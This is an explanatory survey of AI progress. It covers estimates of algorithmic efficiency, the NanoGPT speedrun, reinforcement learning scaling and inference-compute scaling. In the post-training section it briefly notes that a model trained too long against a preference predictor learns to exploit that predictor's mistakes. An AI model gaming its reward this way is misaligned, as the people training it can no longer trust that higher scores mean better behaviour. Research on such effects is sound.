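Researchers adopted better algorithms while they were also scaling up, so a statistical fit can easily attribute the effect of one to the other. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) points out that the data exponent β in Ho and colleagues' fit is only about 0.04. Experiments that vary the data and keep the algorithm fixed can give much higher values, such as the 0.37 in the corrected Chinchilla constants. The estimated rate of progress depends on *b*/β, so too low a β makes progress look too fast. Whitfill's first-pass estimate is that the rate is about nine times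 too high, and correcting it would lengthen the halving time from 8.4 months to more than six years. That correction is probably too large, because Ho and colleagues' preferred version leaves out the irreducible loss *E*, which by itself lowers the exponents. The bias could also make progress look too slow if companies with the most data also have the best algorithms, because the fit would then attribute some of the algorithms' gains to data.

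### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the innovations behind the 22,000-fold gain. They removed modern components from a small Transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. For most components, the compute needed less than doubled. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the individual gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped. Adding published estimates for changes they had not tested still left the total below 100×.

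They propose that the largest gains depend on scale. They trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes and found that reducible loss fell as compute^(−0.067) for LSTMs and compute^(−0.093) for modern Transformers. Because the exponents differ, the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach one level of loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. By these exponents, each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies that ratio by about 2.4. A Transformer without the improvements made since 2017 had almost the same exponent as a modern one.

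Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they take as the compute frontier for notable models in 2023:

| Change | Multiplier at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× |
| Kaplan's to Hoffmann's division of compute | 3.7× |
| Everything else tested or estimated | 2.6× |
| Total | about 3,360× |

The first two changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues had credited the Transformer with a gain of only about 7×.

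The total is very uncertain because it relies on extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude of compute, from experiments whose largest LSTM had 20.5 million parameters. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% can lower the total to 485× or raise it to 35,860×. An earlier version of the paper extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP and got more than 20,000×. The finding that the two scale-dependent changes were the main source of progress is more secure, because it held throughout the sensitivity tests.

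If it is right, a single yearly rate is misleading, because the rate depends on the reference model. For example, a series of modern Transformers might be trained with more compute each year, all using the same further improvement that doubles efficiency at any scale. They would seem to become 63% more efficient every year compared with LSTMs, even if nothing new was invented. But they would always be twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so yearly progress measured against those would be zero.

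This can lead forecasters to count the same gain twice. A modern scaling law already includes the Transformer's steeper slope. If forecasters use that law to estimate the return on compute, then add an efficiency rate measured against older designs, they count part of the slope again. Most estimates can't correct for this. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), for example, assumes that efficiency improves equally fast at 10²¹ and 10²⁵ FLOP, because there was too little data to test the assumption.

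### Progress at the frontier and below it

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used a regression to split differences in scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, into the effects of compute, release date, developer and the individual model. Between the first and last parts of the period, advances shared across the industry had the same effect as a 7.5× increase in compute, or roughly 3.5× a year. But compute accounted for 80 to 90% of the best models' performance.

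Mertens and colleagues estimate that the top models' compute grew nearly 5,000×, which looks too high. Their first top model, Llama 2 70B, took about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, and Epoch AI estimates that their last, GPT-4.5, took only about 76 times as much. Even by this lower estimate, compute grew by about twice as many orders of magnitude as shared efficiency did.

Efficiency matters much more for models behind the frontier. In the same data, the compute that major developers needed for a score of 15% fell 50-fold. Efficiency also varied between individual models. After accounting for developer and release date, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would have needed 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th percentile. A trend drawn through a few record-setting models could therefore reflect which models happened to be efficient.

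### Data or model design?

None of these studies separates the effect of better data from that of better algorithms. Patel and Han (2026) tested the two separately in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose an open model recipe and a public dataset that represented the state of the art. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The earliest dataset was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit, and the latest was UltraFineWeb, which is much larger and more carefully filtered. They trained combinations of recipes and datasets from different years with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks because loss on a fixed text would have favored models trained on the dataset most similar to it.

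At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data gave a 12.0× gain, and better models gave 3.7×. The two effects were mostly independent, since adding them explained 88% of the variation in scores. The combined gain is about 44×, or 1.9× a year.

This is more consistent with Gundlach and colleagues' results than it first appears. The experiment starts in 2019, when the Transformer was already in use, and both studies find that later changes to model design saved little compute at small scale. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data.

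Patel and Han give reasons why careful data selection may matter less for large models. A small model has little capacity, so developers must choose its text carefully, while a large one may be able to learn from a messier collection. Strict filtering also leaves less text, and a frontier model would have to train on it dozens of times. This is a bigger problem for models trained far past the Chinchilla optimum.

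The 3.7× figure for model design may be too low for a different reason. Much research on design makes larger runs possible by keeping training stable or fitting the model into memory. An experiment at 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a millionth of GPT-4's compute, cannot measure that benefit.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The best public record of efficiency gains comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a language model as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Participants train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed text collection. Between May 2024 and March 2026, they set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

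That is about 6.5× a year, but much of the early progress came from catching up with known methods. In an analysis published in April, METR (2026) used Claude Code to classify each record. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries contributed a 6.7× speedup, adapted ideas 3.0× and ideas invented in the contest 1.6×. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention, the Muon optimizer, which Moonshot later used for Kimi K2. About a third of the later records were inventions. Gundlach's *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* counts from GPT-2's release in 2019 instead and gets 1.6× a year, or about 2.2× with a rough allowance for better data. According to the post, some of the tricks probably work only on small models.

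Four of the 77 records credit an AI system alongside a human. METR judged the ideas behind all four to be shallow or moderate, though one system, Station, found that the software had been ignoring a setting, unnoticed, for months. Four records are too few to show that AI systems have shallower ideas than people, and METR found these four similar to other recent records. Nobody has disclosed how many attempts failed, how much compute the systems used or how closely people guided them.

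In July, METR (2026) tested AI agents directly, starting from record 78. It estimated from interviews with two frequent contributors that each further 1% speedup costs about $2,500 in human labor. It then measured each agent's expenditure horizon, the budget beyond which people would have achieved more for the same money. After more than $10,000 of spending, the horizons were between zero and $3,000, equivalent to a speedup of little more than 1%. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did. METR thinks its setup wasted money on experiments but doubts that a cheaper one would have raised the maximum speedup.

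Newer models did better on a related task. In Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, Claude Fable 5 worked alone for almost nine days and closed 81.7% of the gap between the starting point and the human record on the contest's optimizer track. Claude Opus 5 came second, closing 53.6%. However, approaching an existing record is easier than beating it, especially if models have seen the winning ideas in training. In June, an AI system from Recursive did beat the main record, cutting it from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, according to a post listed in Backlist's *@ypwang61*. By METR's estimate, that 3% improvement would have cost about $7,500 in human labor.

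### Which efficiency forecasts can be checked?

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) compares the published estimates and finds that their error bars span about 1.1× to 300× a year. Its author, Anson Ho, who also led the 2024 study, now guesses that progress is 10× a year when post-training is included, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×.

| Estimate | Period | What it measures | Yearly factor |
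|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Loss on standard texts | 2.7× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Loss, extrapolated to large models | 2.1× |
| Mertens and colleagues | 2022–2025 | MMLU-Pro, shared advances only | about 3.5× |
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | Easy benchmarks at 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.9× |
| Gundlach, speedrun | 2019–2026 | Loss at fixed size and data | 1.6× |
| Epoch AI | Best guess in 2026 | Capabilities, including post-training | 10× |

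Some of these figures are close to each other, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) notes that an estimate based on falling prices per token is also about 3× a year. But the estimates measure different things, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

A forecast can be checked if it specifies the target, the test, the scale and the reference method. One example is "The speedrun record will fall below one minute by June 2027." A forecast of the least compute an open model will need to match GPT-3 on MMLU can also be checked, if developers publish their parameter and token counts. Even then, the result may be hard to interpret, because a developer can train a small model on a larger one's outputs. DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of BERT, an early Transformer model, with 3% of its training compute, but the 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT itself.

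Outsiders can't check a claim that frontier efficiency grows 3× a year, because the companies don't publish their compute and nobody trains a 2023 recipe at 2026 scale for comparison. The estimate that effective compute grows 15× a year has the same weakness, because it multiplies compute growth by an efficiency rate. It also treats the two as independent. If the largest efficiency gains depend on scale, slower growth in compute would also slow measured efficiency growth.

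Discovering algorithms also takes compute, because some improvements only help at large scale. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports that three improvements that work at any size gave a combined gain of about 3.5× in a 165-million-parameter model, while the advances that need large scale, above all the Transformer, gave 10× to 50×. Multi-query attention, a way to save memory, seemed to offer little in 2019 because small models had memory to spare. Conversely, Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that look good at small scale but fail at large scale.

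The researcher Tom Davidson objects that developers can extrapolate from small experiments. He adds that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though fewer training runs are now at the frontier. Josephson replies that even a small experiment at a leading lab may now use hundreds of H100s.

Anthropic's 2026 models illustrate the problem, because little of their improvement came from larger final training runs. Epoch AI made a similar observation about the industry in February and thought better data was the more likely explanation. But a multiplier calculated from final runs leaves out the compute used for experiments, which can be most of a company's research compute. If Anthropic also used more compute for experiments, part of its algorithmic progress came from that increase, and outsiders can't tell how much without a record of the experiments.

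## What has reinforcement learning added, and how does it scale?

Most of these efficiency estimates cover pretraining, but much of the improvement since 2024 came from the next stage, post-training. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, post-training was a small final step. People compared the model's answers, a second model learned to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning adjusted the first model to produce answers the second scored highly. Developers kept this stage short because human judgments are expensive and a model trained for too long against a predictor learns to exploit the predictor's mistakes. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes the models of 2020 to 2023 as pretrained on ever more text "with a tiny bit of other training on top".

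Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the predicted preference with an automatic check. The check costs almost nothing and is harder to exploit, so developers could run this stage for much longer. OpenAI did so with o1 in 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025. Automatic checks can't cover everything in post-training. Kaplan notes that the reinforcement learning stage also teaches models to be helpful, honest and harmless.

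### One training step

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe a setup in enough detail to follow a single step. The software picks 48 math problems, and the model writes 16 attempts at each, with up to about 14,000 tokens per attempt. A checking program ignores the reasoning and looks only at the final answer. A correct attempt earns a reward of 1 and an incorrect one −1. The software then calculates each attempt's advantage:

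advantage = reward − average reward of the 16 attempts at that problem

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct. The average reward is −0.5, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.5 and each incorrect one −0.5. The update raises the probability of the tokens in correct attempts and lowers it for those in incorrect attempts, in proportion to the advantage. If only one attempt succeeds, its advantage is 1.875, so a rare success has more influence than a common one. The full recipe also rescales the advantages and limits how far one step can change the model. The updated model then attempts the next 48 problems.

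If all 16 attempts succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves some of the time, and harder ones as it improves.

Reinforcement learning uses most of its hardware to generate the model's attempts at tasks. In Khatri and colleagues' usual setup, 64 of the 80 chips did this, and the other 16 updated the model.

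### GPT-4o and o3

GPT-4o and o3 have nearly identical pretraining losses, so the gap between their scores shows how much difference post-training can make. GPT-4o scores 127 and o3 scores 149 on Anthropic's version of ECI, compared with 129 and 147 on Epoch AI's own. At their usual rate, models without reasoning training would have taken roughly three years to gain the 18 points on Epoch AI's version, while OpenAI took eleven months. Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

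The comparison is not a controlled experiment, though. Unlike GPT-4o, o3 is a reasoning model, and according to OpenAI's system card it can also browse the web, run Python and crop or transform images while it reasons. Reinforcement learning was probably not the only new training, either. The AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* describes OpenAI's reasoning training as some combination of reinforcement learning on automatically graded problems and fine-tuning on high-quality data.

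Epoch AI points out that heavier reinforcement learning, written reasoning and more inference compute all arrived within a few months of one another. The 22 points are therefore their combined effect. Dividing the points among the three would be somewhat artificial anyway, because reinforcement learning does much to make long reasoning useful.

At first, reinforcement learning needed little extra training compute. Epoch AI attributes o1's large gains over GPT-4o on science and math questions to a new method rather than a much bigger training run.

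### How fast did the compute grow?

Developers have published few figures for this stage, and they are hard to compare:

| Model | Reinforcement learning compute | Relative to pretraining | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 6 × 10²³ FLOP | about 20% | Outside estimate |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 100,000 chip-hours | 3.75% | DeepSeek's figures |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | about 10²³ FLOP | under 1% | Nvidia's chip-hours |
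| Phi-4-reasoning | under 10²⁰ FLOP | under 0.01% | Microsoft's training details |
| o3 | 10 times o1's | unknown | OpenAI's launch chart |
| Grok 4 | "pretraining scale" | roughly equal | xAI's announcement |

The R1 estimate was probably too high. It assumes that the model generated about 2 trillion tokens during training. R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and generating a token and then training on it takes about 8 FLOP per parameter, which gives 8 × (37 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²), or 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI puts the cost at about $1 million, which would buy 500,000 chip-hours at $2 each. That is five times what DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, a version trained without worked examples, although R1-Zero was a separate run, so both figures could be right.

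The two smallest figures show that a model can reason well after very little reinforcement learning of its own. Nvidia first trained Llama-Nemotron Ultra on solutions written by R1, and Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning on solutions from o3-mini. A forecaster therefore can't use a model's benchmark scores to infer how much reinforcement learning it received.

OpenAI released o3 four months after o1. Its launch chart plots scores on the AIME math competition against training compute and shows o3 with ten times the compute of o1. It is unclear from the chart whether this is total training compute or only the compute used for reasoning training. Epoch AI thinks it must be reasoning training alone, because an early version of o1 scored about 25% with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute, which would be implausible if that were its total training compute. OpenAI describes an additional order of magnitude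 "in both training compute and inference-time reasoning", so the chart can't show the effect of the extra training alone.

For Grok 4, in July 2025, xAI announced that it had run reinforcement learning at pretraining scale on a cluster of 200,000 chips. Khatri and colleagues describe the increase over Grok 3 as similar to OpenAI's tenfold jump. This seems inconsistent with Epoch AI's estimates of total training compute, which are 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 3 and only 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4. xAI may have been counting chip time. Chips do far fewer operations per hour when they generate text, as reinforcement learning requires, than when they train on it. If they averaged a quarter as many during reinforcement learning as during pretraining, equal chip time would make reinforcement learning a fifth of Grok 4's total, or 10²⁶ FLOP. That would leave 4 × 10²⁶ for pretraining, which is well within the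 uncertainty of the Grok 3 estimate.

### The predicted slowdown

Tenfold growth every four months is 1,000-fold growth a year. Soon after o3's release, Epoch AI argued that once reinforcement learning used as much compute as pretraining, its compute growth would have to slow to that of total training compute, about 4× a year. Progress in reasoning models might then slow too.

Going from R1's estimated 6 × 10²³ FLOP of reinforcement learning to Grok 4's total training compute of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP takes about three tenfold increases. At three to five months each, starting from R1's release, reinforcement learning would have caught up with that total between October 2025 and April 2026. Epoch AI expected convergence by 2026. It also listed other things that might stop the growth earlier, including a shortage of suitable problems, poor transfer beyond math and coding, and the cost of the experiments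 needed to find a training method that works.

The forecast about compute was almost certainly right. xAI was near parity by July 2025, if its description is accurate. Another year of 1,000-fold growth from 10²⁶ FLOP would have required 10²⁹ FLOP, which would have taken all the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 more than four years at 40% utilization. No developer has published figures that show when growth slowed or by how much.

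Capabilities kept improving. The best ECI score rose from 136 for o1-preview to 147 for o3 in seven months, or about 19 points a year. From o3 to Claude Fable 5, in June 2026, it rose by about 13 points a year, which is slower but still about twice the rate for models without reasoning training. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's best score rose from 156.2 to 161.7 in eleven weeks of early 2026, though each score could be off by about three points. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the record then rose to 166 with GPT-6 Astra.

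Epoch AI had said only that progress might slow, and that better data and algorithms could keep it going. OpenAI's improved pretraining in 2026 is one likely reason that progress continued. nostalgebraist suggests another, that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI, which would explain why its ECI trend steepened later. Many people credit Anthropic's speedup to AI coding agents, but nobody had explained OpenAI's earlier speedup that way, when agents were much weaker. If nostalgebraist is right, the same one-time boost raised the industry's frontier twice, and the slowdown may only be delayed. Anthropic has not published how much compute it used for reinforcement learning, so outsiders can't check the timing.

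### ScaleRL and the S-shaped curve

Khatri and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, wanted to forecast the results of reinforcement learning as researchers already did for pretraining. They spent more than 400,000 chip-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters and a collection of 53,000 math problems. They set aside 1,000 of the problems and measured how often the model solved them as training went on. The pass rate followed an S-shaped curve:

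R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here *R* is the pass rate after compute *C*, and *R*₀ is the starting pass rate. *A* is the ceiling, the pass rate that the run would approach with unlimited compute. *C*_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. In one comparison *B* was 2.01 for the recommended recipe. With *B* equal to 2, the formula gives:

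| Compute relative to *C*_mid | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|
| ¼ | 6% |
| ½ | 20% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 4 | 94% |
| 10 | 99% |

The ceiling and the efficiency respond to different choices. In an early experiment, computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The order of the problems and the method of rescaling advantages mostly affected efficiency. Larger batches and longer attempts slowed training at first but also raised the ceiling, so a developer who picks the recipe that leads after a short trial may end up with a lower ceiling. Model size also mattered a great deal. Llama 4 Scout, which has 17 billion active parameters, overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with one-sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

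Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and tested how well they could forecast its results. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run and extended it to 100,000. The forecast ceiling was 0.645, and the pass rate leveled off near 0.65. For Scout, they fitted the first 16,000 hours and successfully predicted the run up to 45,000. When they repeated a smaller run three times, the fitted ceilings were within 0.015 of their average.

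The forecasts work only if training remains stable. Khatri and colleagues' initial recipe broke down after about 3,500 hours, when more than a tenth of attempts were hitting the length limit. No curve fitted to the early part of the run could have predicted this.

### How this differs from a pretraining law

ScaleRL's successful forecasts extrapolated by a factor of two or three. Marin's pretraining forecast covered a factor of 300, and OpenAI's for GPT-4 a factor of at least 10,000. ScaleRL also used the early part of a run to predict the rest of that run, rather than small models to predict a large one. Khatri and colleagues leave a reinforcement learning law that predicts large models from small ones to future work.

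The shapes differ too. Well past the midpoint, the S-curve is approximately

R ≈ A − D/C^B

where *D* is a constant. The remaining gap therefore shrinks as a power of compute, as reducible loss does in pretraining, but much faster. With *B* equal to 2, doubling the compute removes three-quarters of the gap. In pretraining, by the corrected Chinchilla constants, doubling the compute removes only about 12% of the reducible loss.

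But the two laws describe different kinds of scaling. Under Chinchilla's law, a developer enlarges both the model and its training text. In the ScaleRL runs, a model of fixed size went through the same problems repeatedly, so it soon approached the limit of what it could learn from them. To go further, a developer needs a better base model, a better recipe or new problems.

A plain power law fits the early part of a run less reliably than the S-curve does. When fitted from 1,500 to 50,000 hours, the power law predicted that the 8-billion-parameter model would eventually solve every problem. Starting the fit at 5,000 hours lowered the predicted ceiling to 0.74. The S-curve predicted a ceiling of 0.645 from both starting points.

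Other developers have reported a straight line instead, with the same gain for each tenfold increase in compute. Meta reported in April 2026 that training scores for its Muse Spark model rose this way with the number of reinforcement learning steps. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the two shapes on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. They fitted both to the first 200 steps and continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute.

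Over the first 200 steps, the S-curve and the straight line were often almost indistinguishable, because the middle of an S-curve is nearly straight. After that, the run trained only on math stayed closer to the straight line. The run trained on math and code leveled off as the S-curve predicted, and the straight line increasingly overestimated its performance. A good straight-line fit is therefore little help in judging how close the ceiling is. Both shapes predicted math scores well but were less reliable for coding and planning, which limits their use for forecasting general ability. ScaleRL's main tests had used held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems.

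### New abilities or better use of old ones?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches new ways of reasoning or makes a model use existing ones more often. One test is to give the model many attempts. If it solves a problem with probability *p* each time, its chance of at least one success in *N* attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If a base model solves one problem 40% of the time and another 0.5% of the time, its average success rate is about 20% with a single attempt but over 99% with 1,024 attempts. If training then raises the first probability to 90% and reduces the second to zero, the single-attempt average more than doubles, to 45%, while the 1,024-attempt average falls to 50%.

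Cheng and colleagues found this pattern more often than any other, especially in math, but they also found the opposite. On BoxNet, a puzzle the Qwen base model rarely solved, training on math raised the single-attempt score from 3.8% to 9.9% and the 1,024-attempt score from 34% to 51%. The effect depended on the base model, the training problems and the test.

They also compared the methods that the model used before and after training. The average number of different methods it used per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. In 12.7% of its answers, however, the trained model used a method that had not appeared in any of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. Those methods may not have been new to the model, since a method that the base model used 2% of the time would usually be missing from 16 answers. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that shifting a model between existing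 methods is enough to produce both the gains and the losses.

### Is reinforcement learning inefficient?

Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning provides very little information for the compute it uses. A model learns something from every token in pretraining, but in reinforcement learning it writes thousands of tokens and then learns only whether the final answer was right, which is at most one bit. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 on OpenAI's code equals 1.3 bits per token, so 14,000 tokens of that code contain about 18,000 bits that the model could not predict. An attempt of the same length in the ScaleRL setup provides at most one bit.

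Ord also estimates that matching the boost from one GPT generation's 100-fold increase in pretraining compute takes about 1,000 times as much inference compute, spent on longer answers. The published results for o1 and o3 suggest that reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference does, so the same boost would take a million-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute. Ord calls this figure an educated guess.

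Critics reply that a low yield of information doesn't by itself imply poor scaling. If reinforcement learning always needed 10,000 times as much compute per bit, the curve of performance against the logarithm of compute would shift sideways but keep its slope. The slope would be shallower only if the yield kept falling as training went on, which could happen if harder tasks require longer attempts.

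The yield also depends on how often the model succeeds. A task it solves half the time provides one bit per attempt, while one it solves once in 1,000 tries provides about 0.01 bits on average. Better pretraining can therefore make reinforcement learning more efficient, which fits Scout's advantage over the smaller model. Bits also differ in value, because much of the information in ordinary text concerns wording and incidental facts, whereas the reward indicates whether the model's approach worked.

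Developers can also reuse the results of reinforcement learning. Once a model has found good solutions, they can train other models on them directly, which provides a training signal from every token. Llama-Nemotron Ultra and Phi-4-reasoning benefited in this way, and Epoch AI suspects that Grok 3's non-reasoning version did too because it scored so well on AIME. A calculation that assigns all the reinforcement learning compute to a single model omits the compute saved in training later ones.

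The million-fold estimate is also hard to test. It relies on early charts for two models from one company, from when reinforcement learning was still a small part of training. Testing it would require a series of models with the same base model and known amounts of reinforcement learning, and no frontier developer has published one.

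## What does more computation at inference buy?

Reinforcement learning helps a model make use of long answers, but the extra length takes more compute every time the model runs. Users can apply this inference compute in three ways. They can let the model reason longer before it answers, or have it make many separate attempts and select one. They can also run it as an agent that takes hundreds or thousands of steps, tests its work and fixes mistakes, sometimes alongside other agents that handle parts of the job.

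### Many attempts

A model that solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt has a 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* chance of at least one success in *k* attempts. Problems in a benchmark vary widely in difficulty, which changes the shape of the curve of success rate against *k*. The table compares one problem that the model solves on 1% of attempts with an imaginary benchmark of four problems, which it solves on 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% of attempts.

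| Attempts per problem | The 1% problem | Average over the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 3% |
| 10 | 10% | 19% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 68% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 91% |

After the first row, the average rises by 23 to 25 points for each tenfold increase, because each increase brings another problem within reach. A wide enough spread of problem difficulty will therefore produce a steady gain per tenfold increase in compute, even if there is nothing special about the model.

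Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, found curves like this for coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt, with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, an open DeepSeek model solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. Repeated attempts could also save money. With the same agent software, five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the issues for $10.80, while one attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51.

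Repeated attempts don't help if *p*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is effectively zero. On a set of competitive programming problems, none of the eight models in the older Pythia family solved any problem in 10,000 attempts.

### Recognizing the right answer

Coverage counts a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, even if nobody can tell which one. Software tests and proof checkers can often identify the correct attempt, but most questions have no such check. On a set of math problems, Brown and colleagues raised the number of attempts by a small Llama 3 model from 100 to 10,000, and coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. They also tried selecting one answer per problem, either by majority vote or with a second model that scored the attempts. With the same increase in attempts, the largest gain from any of these methods was from 40.5% to 41.4% of problems answered correctly.

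Voting fails because it favors common answers. If the correct answer appears in 1% of attempts and some wrong answer in 5%, more attempts make it more certain that the wrong answer will get more votes. Brown and colleagues read 105 correct attempts at easier math problems and found sound reasoning in over 90%, so most were not lucky guesses, and a better judge could have used the reasoning to help identify them.

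Even automatic checks can be wrong. In SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the issues had tests that gave inconsistent results for the same solution. When a model makes hundreds of attempts at an issue, a faulty test is more likely to pass at least one incorrect solution.

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, looked for better ways to use a fixed amount of inference compute on high-school competition math. Their model could revise an answer repeatedly, or it could make separate attempts while a second model scored each step. Revision tended to work better on easy questions, where the first attempt was usually close, while hard questions needed a search over different approaches. Choosing the method by difficulty performed as well as the usual approach of picking the best of many separate attempts, and used about a quarter of the compute. That saving is somewhat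 overstated because it excludes the compute used to estimate difficulty, which took 2,048 attempts per question.

They also asked whether inference could replace training, by comparing the model with one about 14 times larger that used the same total compute. Suppose both models train on *X* tokens and the larger one generates *Y* tokens over its lifetime. With 6 FLOP per parameter for each training token and 2 for each generated one, the smaller model can afford to generate

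14 + 39 × X/Y

times as many tokens per question. If *X* is ten times *Y*, that is 404 times as many. If *Y* is ten times *X*, it is only 18. Extra inference was often the better choice on easy and intermediate questions, especially for a lightly used model. On the hardest questions it did very little, and the larger model was better.

*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) took this much further, reporting that a 1-billion-parameter model outscored a 405-billion-parameter one on a similar math test. However, competition math suits small models unusually well because the problems require little outside knowledge.

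### OpenAI's o1 chart

When OpenAI announced o1, it published a chart of the model's accuracy on the AIME math competition against inference compute. *Scaling inference* describes accuracy as rising linearly with the logarithm of compute. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), the chart shows accuracy rising from about 20% to about 80% with 100 times more compute, or 30 percentage points per tenfold increase.

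Unlike coverage, the chart's measure counts only one answer per question, so o1 had to settle on the right answer itself. Brown and colleagues' selection methods lacked the ability to recognize a good answer, but training had given o1 some of that ability.

A straight line on a logarithmic scale means steeply diminishing returns. If 20% accuracy costs $1, then 50% costs $10 and 80% costs $100. The line also has to bend soon, because at 30 points per tenfold increase in compute, going from 80% to 100% would take less than five times the compute. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axis, so outsiders can't use the chart to forecast accuracy for a given amount of compute.

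### Where the returns flatten

In 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested agents with far larger token budgets than most evaluations allow. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering benchmarks by about 25%. On AISI's own cybersecurity tasks, agents needed at least 10 million tokens to solve about 8% of the tasks, and up to 50 million for some of them. No model completed The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

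On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model's score leveled off within its usual budget. AISI's explanation is that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its work, for example by running code or testing an exploit, and little where feedback is weak.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds that performance levels off beyond some number of tokens for models from every release period. It estimates that cutting training compute by a factor of ten requires about 25 times as much inference compute to compensate. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) notes that a test's rules may prevent a model from using extra compute that would otherwise help, which can also make performance level off.

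Performance now levels off at larger token budgets than it used to. In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular found that recent models could make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than typical cybersecurity evaluations allowed. McFadyen and colleagues attribute most of the improvement between generations to solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably, rather than to using fewer tokens. But AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

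Because newer models gain more from large token budgets, the measured rate of progress depends on the budget. AISI estimated the length of cybersecurity tasks that models complete 80% of the time. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million.

### Did spending buy the recent gains?

If agents complete longer tasks only because companies spend more and more on each task, the trend will stop when agents cost more than people. To investigate this, Ord (2025), in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, calculated an hourly cost for each model by dividing the cost of a task at the model's time horizon by the hours the task would take a person.

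METR published a chart of time horizons against spending per task, which included human engineers at about $120 an hour. Ord found the point on each model's curve where the cost per hour was lowest, and the point where more spending gained little, which he defined as needing 10% more money for a 1% longer horizon. Grok 4 cost $0.40 an hour at its cheapest and $13 where its curve began to level off. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour for 45-minute tasks and $120 for two-hour tasks. The cost of o3 rose from $40 to $350 an hour, and at the higher price it would still fail half the time.

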